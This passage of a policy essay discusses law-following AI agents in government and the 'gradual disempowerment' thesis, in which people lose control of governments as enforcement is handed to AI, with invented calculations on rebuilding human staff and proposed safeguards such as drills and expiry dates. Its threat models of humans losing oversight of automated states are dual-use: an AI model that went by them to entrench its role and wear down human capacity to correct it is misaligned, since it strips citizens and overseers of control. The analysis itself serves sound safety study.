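O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be "law-following". Such an agent would serve the person it works for but refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. In the prison example, it would not forge the note even if the governor told it to. The agent would interpret statutes and court decisions as a lawyer does, so programmers would not need to turn each law into code. A government would have to test whether an agent obeys the law before using it.

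AI companies can also train their models to refuse harmful requests based on values the companies choose. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate basis, because elected representatives make it and courts settle disputes about what it means. Companies have not fully adopted law as the basis for refusals. Kolt notes that the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does not include obeying the law among its absolute limits.

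A law-following agent would refuse to rig an election, but it would carry out a cruel order if the order was legal, so it would not be a substitute for an official who has a conscience. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and say that their agents would be only "a bit more angelic" than many humans. If a dictator first took control of the legislature and courts, the agents might keep obeying because the dictator's orders had become lawful.

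### Who decides what the law is

An agent can refuse illegal orders only if it can tell which orders are illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own legal reasoning, but an agent that acted on an eccentric conclusion could destabilise the legal system. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an act legal.

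An AI agent can't always work out what the law requires by predicting how a court would rule, because many of the rules that bind a government never come before a court. The US president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent could lawfully reject the president's interpretation. This matters because a president planning to seize power would probably claim that the plan was legal.

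Judges could become too powerful as well. If every agent followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change the behaviour of all of them in a day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such cases first.

Prediction could also keep the law from changing. An agent on a Montgomery bus in 1955 would have had to choose between the local segregation rules and a Supreme Court decision that was still almost a year away. If it had followed the local rules, it would have helped enforce a law the Court later rejected. If everyone had waited for the Court to rule before disobeying those rules, the Court might have had no case to decide.

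### Obedience as a form of enforcement

An AI agent that refuses a police chief's illegal orders limits the power of the state, but one that refuses an ordinary citizen's illegal requests enforces the law against that citizen, much as a speed limiter does. If people came to do most things through AI agents, law-following agents could bring society close to complete enforcement without any new cameras. In Minnesota in 1980, when sodomy was a crime there, a strictly law-following assistant might have refused to help two men rent a one-bedroom flat.

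O'Keefe and colleagues present this partly as a benefit, since the state could spend less on policing AI agents and intrude less on their owners' privacy. They care most that agents obey core criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on causing harm, and they don't want agents to obey every law perfectly. They accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve, but they have not settled how much to allow.

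More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's proceedings, one concern was that automation could lead to strict enforcement of rules that officials rarely enforce, such as parts of the EU's data protection law, even if legislators never expected it. Designers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and the agents would then apply that choice to everybody.

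Participants disagreed about whether privately owned agents need built-in obedience. Some thought it would be enough to hold companies liable for their agents, much as employers are for their employees. Others doubted this because companies would insure themselves, and insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have improved security much. But few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

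The argument about correcting bad laws is also a reason to treat government and private agents differently. There is a good case that an agent that can imprison people or cut off their benefits should obey the law strictly. Except for serious crimes, a citizen's agent could warn its owner that an act is illegal and leave the choice to them, as long as the owner remained responsible for the act.

Some participants preferred to give AI agents something like a trustee's duty of loyalty, which could extend to both the user and the public. That might leave more room for leniency, but a machine would then decide who deserved it. Participants also disagreed about placing legal duties on the agents themselves. Some thought this would distract from the companies that build them, while others thought an agent with duties would also need some rights, such as the right to appeal.

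An enforcer can obey the law without punishing every breach. Police officers may lawfully let a driver off with a warning, so a law-following agent could do the same. But a government could just as lawfully tell its agents to fine every offender, and the agents would have no legal ground to refuse.

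## The gradual handover of enforcement to AI

Even if AI agents refused every illegal order, a government that used them could enforce its laws with far fewer people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their governments through changes like this, without any AI trying to seize power. They expect the loss to come from a long series of ordinary decisions that each seem sensible at the time.

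### Why governments need people

Elections are the most obvious reason governments serve their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on their citizens may matter even more. Governments need people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and army, and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, which is harder if the government mistreats their families and neighbours.

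AI could weaken this dependence. Automated police would have no relatives among the protesters, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. If AI also did most of the economy's work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would rely less on taxes on wages.

Governments also have strong reasons to adopt AI. They may fear falling behind rival countries, want to save money, or prefer software that doesn't take bribes or resist their policies. Suppose a tax office lets AI choose whom to audit because it finds more evasion. A few years later, the office lets AI settle simple cases, since staff nearly always agree with it. Then it stops replacing inspectors who retire. The office eventually loses the ability to work without AI, though nobody decided that it should.

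Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and government to reinforce one another. If AI takes many people's jobs, for example, voters may ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would relieve poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Some of these premises have much better support than others:

| Premise | Kind of claim | Support |
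|---|---|---|
| Governments serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation | Empirical, about the past | Historical research, though other explanations are possible |
| Governments have strong reasons to automate enforcement | Empirical, about the present | Good, as the spread of speed cameras shows |
| AI will be able to do nearly all enforcement, including police work | Empirical, about the future | Partial: software decides many simple cases, but arrests and patrols still need people |
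| Governments that need people less will serve them less | Prediction | A comparison with countries that live on oil money |
| Changes in the economy, culture and government will speed one another up | Prediction | Plausible examples, but no measurements |
| People will be unable to reverse the change | Prediction | No example so far |
| Losing influence is bad even if life becomes safer and richer | Value judgement | Evidence can't settle it |

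The last premise matters because Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Someone who cares only about those results may not mind the loss of influence, at least while the results stay good.

### The comparison with oil states

In political science, a "rentier state" is a country whose government gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, also makes the comparison with rentier states. It claims that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have little incentive to look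 after them.

That isn't true of Saudi Arabia and Oman, rich countries with extensive public services. They suggest instead that a government with plenty of oil money can look after its citizens without giving them much say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and has remained one. A country that already has strong courts and fair elections might therefore cope well with AI revenue. However, all these governments still need people as police officers and soldiers, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed people for almost nothing.

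### A loop of delegation and decay

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how delegating decisions to AI could lead governments to delegate even more. In its imagined scenario, set around 2049, governments use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice making decisions, experts leave, and the government becomes less able to question what the AI does, which makes further delegation seem sensible.

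Sahoo adds that crises make this worse, because governments keep moving money and analysts from long-term work to whatever is attracting attention. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With procedures for contesting decisions and rules that reserve attention for important problems, this takes 25 to 35 years but still happens. No government has gone through this process, so these estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions.

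A feedback loop doesn't have to end in total loss. Suppose a first handover costs an agency 10% of its capacity to judge cases, and each percentage point it loses leads to further delegation that costs another half a point. The losses are then 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20%. In general:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − further loss caused by each point lost)

If each lost point leads to the loss of another 0.9 points, the total loss is 100%. The danger therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, which nobody has measured for an enforcement agency.

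In several of the cases described earlier, governments and companies interrupted the loop by delegating less after automation visibly failed or annoyed enough people. YouTube brought back its reviewers after its software removed too many videos, Michigan's agency stopped automatic fraud findings after its staff complained, and Ontario banned speed cameras that many drivers disliked. AI that made fewer mistakes would give governments and companies fewer reasons to cut back.

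Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this danger "failure by success". They gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, some made by officials and some with AI. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the description stressed that the government would come to depend on the AI, or that the AI's decisions were hard to understand or challenge. The public may well object to a handover, then, provided someone points out the risk. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether any government had lost capacity.

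### Do AI systems wear down institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue more broadly in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI erodes expertise, cuts short the debates in which people reconsider rules, and isolates colleagues from one another. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that when officials apply a rule themselves, they can notice that it works badly, debate it and make exceptions. Once a machine applies it, the rule is harder to see and fewer people get the chance to question it. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that automatic enforcement makes institutions rigid and weakens public support for them. Michigan's income-spreading rule partly fits this account, although staff and judges did notice the problem.

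The evidence on expertise is thinner. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. People can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it, so the survey doesn't show that the workers lost skills. The article's claim that AI can rarely produce truly original ideas is also out of date. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches to AI, not to every possible one.

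Hartzog and Silbey admit that many institutions were already fragile and ineffective, and that removing AI wouldn't necessarily fix them. Calling AI a "death sentence" for institutions is therefore much too strong, given their evidence. A more defensible claim is that AI can make a badly run institution harder to correct, as compliance software did at TD Bank.

### What governments have handed over

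By 2026, governments had handed over some enforcement almost completely, but mostly to simple software. Dutch traffic fines and Michigan's fraud findings came from fixed rules. Governments have tended to use AI to find cases or advise officials. In Spain, the regional government of Valencia introduced SALER, which looks for financial irregularities in public contracts. Goldsmith and Yang describe it as an early-warning tool because civil servants decide what each alert means and whether to act on it. The AI match that led police to Angela Lipps was also formally advice, but officers acted on it, with terrible results.

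The United States has gone further in using AI to watch people. Hartzog and Silbey report that the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal spending, used AI to monitor government employees and target immigrants. It also combined databases that agencies had kept separate to protect privacy and due process. This change was deliberate rather than gradual, because political leaders openly wanted a smaller civil service and could use AI to replace some of its work.

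So far, Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models is a better example than any of these government systems of AI taking over enforcement decisions that require judgment. A government could also use language models to decide benefit claims or tax disputes, and experience with simpler software may be a poor guide to the effects.

### Costly, temporary and permanent loss

Critics often call a handover "irreversible" when they mean only that reversing it would be expensive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate permanent loss of control from dependence and from temporary interruptions. Applied to enforcement, their distinction gives three situations:

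| Situation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly dependence | People could take the work back now, but at a high price | TD Bank could have hired more investigators years earlier but wanted to save money |
| Temporary inability | People want the work back but must first train staff or repair records | Denmark's debt collectors after the tax authority switched off its software |
| Permanent loss | People no longer have any realistic way to take the work back | None of the cases described earlier |

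The second situation can last a long time without becoming the third. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. To show that the loss is permanent, someone would have to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

Deskilling alone probably couldn't permanently end people's capacity to govern themselves. People invented tax inspection and benefit hearings, and they could relearn them from records, retired officials or other countries. This might take decades, and many people could suffer in the meantime. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to keep stopping people from trying, such as a government that no longer needed their consent and had machines to enforce its will. The most alarming version of the argument therefore depends much more on the loss of political control than on the loss of skill.

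### An invented agency of 1,000 enforcers

A simple calculation shows how long a temporary inability could last. The agency and all its numbers are invented:

- The agency has 1,000 trained enforcers when AI takes over their cases.
- It moves them to other duties and stops hiring. Each year, 10% of those who remain leave.
- When it decides to reclaim enforcement, every four remaining enforcers can train one recruit a year.
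- During the rebuilding, 10% of the staff still leave each year.

The number left after a given period of automation is:

enforcers left = 1,000 × 0.9^(years of automation)

Once rebuilding starts, the agency gains 25% a year through training and loses 10%, so it grows by 15% a year:

years to rebuild = ln(1,000 ÷ enforcers left) ÷ ln(1.15)

The last column of the table replaces training by colleagues with an outside academy that can supply 150 recruits a year.

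| Years of automation | Enforcers left | Years to rebuild, training by colleagues | Years to rebuild, outside academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 590 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 206 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 42 | 22.6 | 10.2 |

After five years of automation, a government could rebuild its human enforcement staff within about one term of office. After fifteen, rebuilding would take nearly three four-year terms if existing enforcers trained the recruits, and a new government could cancel it at any point. With this kind of training, the delay keeps growing the longer automation lasts. If the academy trains the recruits, the delay never exceeds about ten and a half years, even if every original enforcer has left. But the academy would have to stay open throughout, perhaps by training staff for other agencies.

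The result depends heavily on how fast enforcers can train recruits. If every *two* enforcers could train a recruit, rebuilding after fifteen years would take less than five years instead of eleven. TD Bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in six months, and at that pace the agency could go from 206 people to 1,000 in a little over a year. But hiring people is quicker than making them competent, as TD found when it brought in contractors to clear its backlog.

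The calculation also assumes that the remaining enforcers are still good at their old job. After fifteen years on other duties, many may need retraining before they can teach anyone. But the agency might persuade some former staff to return, and it might need only a few hundred people for the most serious cases.

### Does discretion disappear?

One objection to the whole argument is Goldsmith and Yang's point that AI moves discretion around an organisation instead of abolishing it. Hartzog and Silbey concede part of this in a footnote, saying that decisions may move "upstream" to the people who design the system.

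The objection is right about most current systems, but a designer's discretion is a poor substitute for an enforcer's, partly because there are far fewer designers. If one person in 100 would notice a harmful rule and complain about it, about ten of 1,000 enforcers would complain. If ten designers replaced them, the chance of even one complaint would be only about 10%. But a designer who does notice may be able to correct the rule everywhere in a day, which no patrol officer or benefit examiner could do.

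### AI on the citizen's side

AI could also help people resist bad enforcement. In Michigan, an AI assistant could have told claimants that they had a questionnaire to answer, explained how the agency had averaged their wages, and drafted an appeal. A charity could have used AI to compare thousands of cases and spot the pattern. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing "AI delegates" that represent people's interests and can keep pace with other AI systems.

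This is a good reason to expect that fewer mistakes like Michigan's will go unchallenged. It would help less against a government that withheld its data or ignored appeals. An agency might also respond to many AI-written appeals by letting its own AI decide them, so that people won more cases but took even less part in the process. AI delegates could protect individuals well without giving anyone practice at enforcing the rules.

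### Elections and courts

Defenders of automation can point out that elected politicians and judges still have the final say. Ontario's government ended speed cameras in two months, and Michigan's supreme court allowed people to seek damages from the state for the harm its fraud findings caused. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A government that depended less on its citizens would also have less to lose by restricting their rights.

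At present, the evidence favours the defenders. In none of the cases described earlier did automation leave an elected government unable to stop a form of enforcement, and the reply concerns a state far more automated than any that exists. But stopping an automated system is easier than replacing it, especially where cases can't wait, as with Denmark's debts. Voters may be much less willing to switch off a system that pays pensions or stops violent crime.

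*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios such as this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, governments would presumably still need people as soldiers and police officers, and the worst outcome would become much less likely. Agencies could still lose their examiners and inspectors, since Michigan automated fraud findings in 2013 using only fixed rules.

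### Keeping a way back

A legislature could give each automated system an expiry date, so that keeping the system required a vote. This would force a public debate, but legislators would have little choice if the agency no longer had anyone who could do the work. In the invented agency, legislators who first reviewed the system after fifteen years would face an eleven-year rebuild, and most would probably renew it. A review every three or four years would come while most of the original staff were still there. The legislature could also require the agency to show at each renewal that it could still work without the system.

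Regular drills could provide that evidence. For one week a year, or for a random 2% of cases throughout the year, people would do the work without AI. Wikipedia's volunteers went through something similar by accident when their anti-vandalism bot failed. A drill at Wimbledon might have revealed that the umpire didn't know what to do when the line-calling system stopped making calls. Switching off the whole system would be risky where cases can't wait, so the random sample is usually the better choice. It would also let the agency compare people's decisions with the machine's. But 2% of cases would occupy only 20 of the 1,000 enforcers full-time, so drills could be much better at detecting a loss of skill than at preventing one.

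An agency that wants to keep more people in practice has to keep paying them. If the invented agency hired enough recruits to keep 500 enforcers working on real cases, it could return to full strength in about five years, however long the automation had lasted. Michigan expected its layoffs to save about $81,000 a year for each job, and at that rate 500 enforcers would cost about $40 million a year. It would be cheaper to keep a smaller group of experienced people who could train recruits quickly, along with manuals, usable records and a list of former staff.

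Sahoo proposes a constitutional rule that only a supermajority could cut such spending, and a requirement for human deliberation on the most important decisions. He accepts that this would be deliberately inefficient. The supermajority rule would protect retained staff from the budget cuts that tend to follow automation, but a constitution is poorly suited to setting the size of a benefits office. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over. Independence matters because a backup that uses the same faulty records as the main system may fail with it, as a backup using Denmark's old debt records would have.

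Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be only stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind those that don't. This competitive pressure is weak for everyday enforcement. A country that keeps some human benefit examiners pays a little more for its welfare system, but its defences are no weaker. The pressure is much stronger for armies and intelligence services, which a government would also need in order to stop its own citizens from taking power back.
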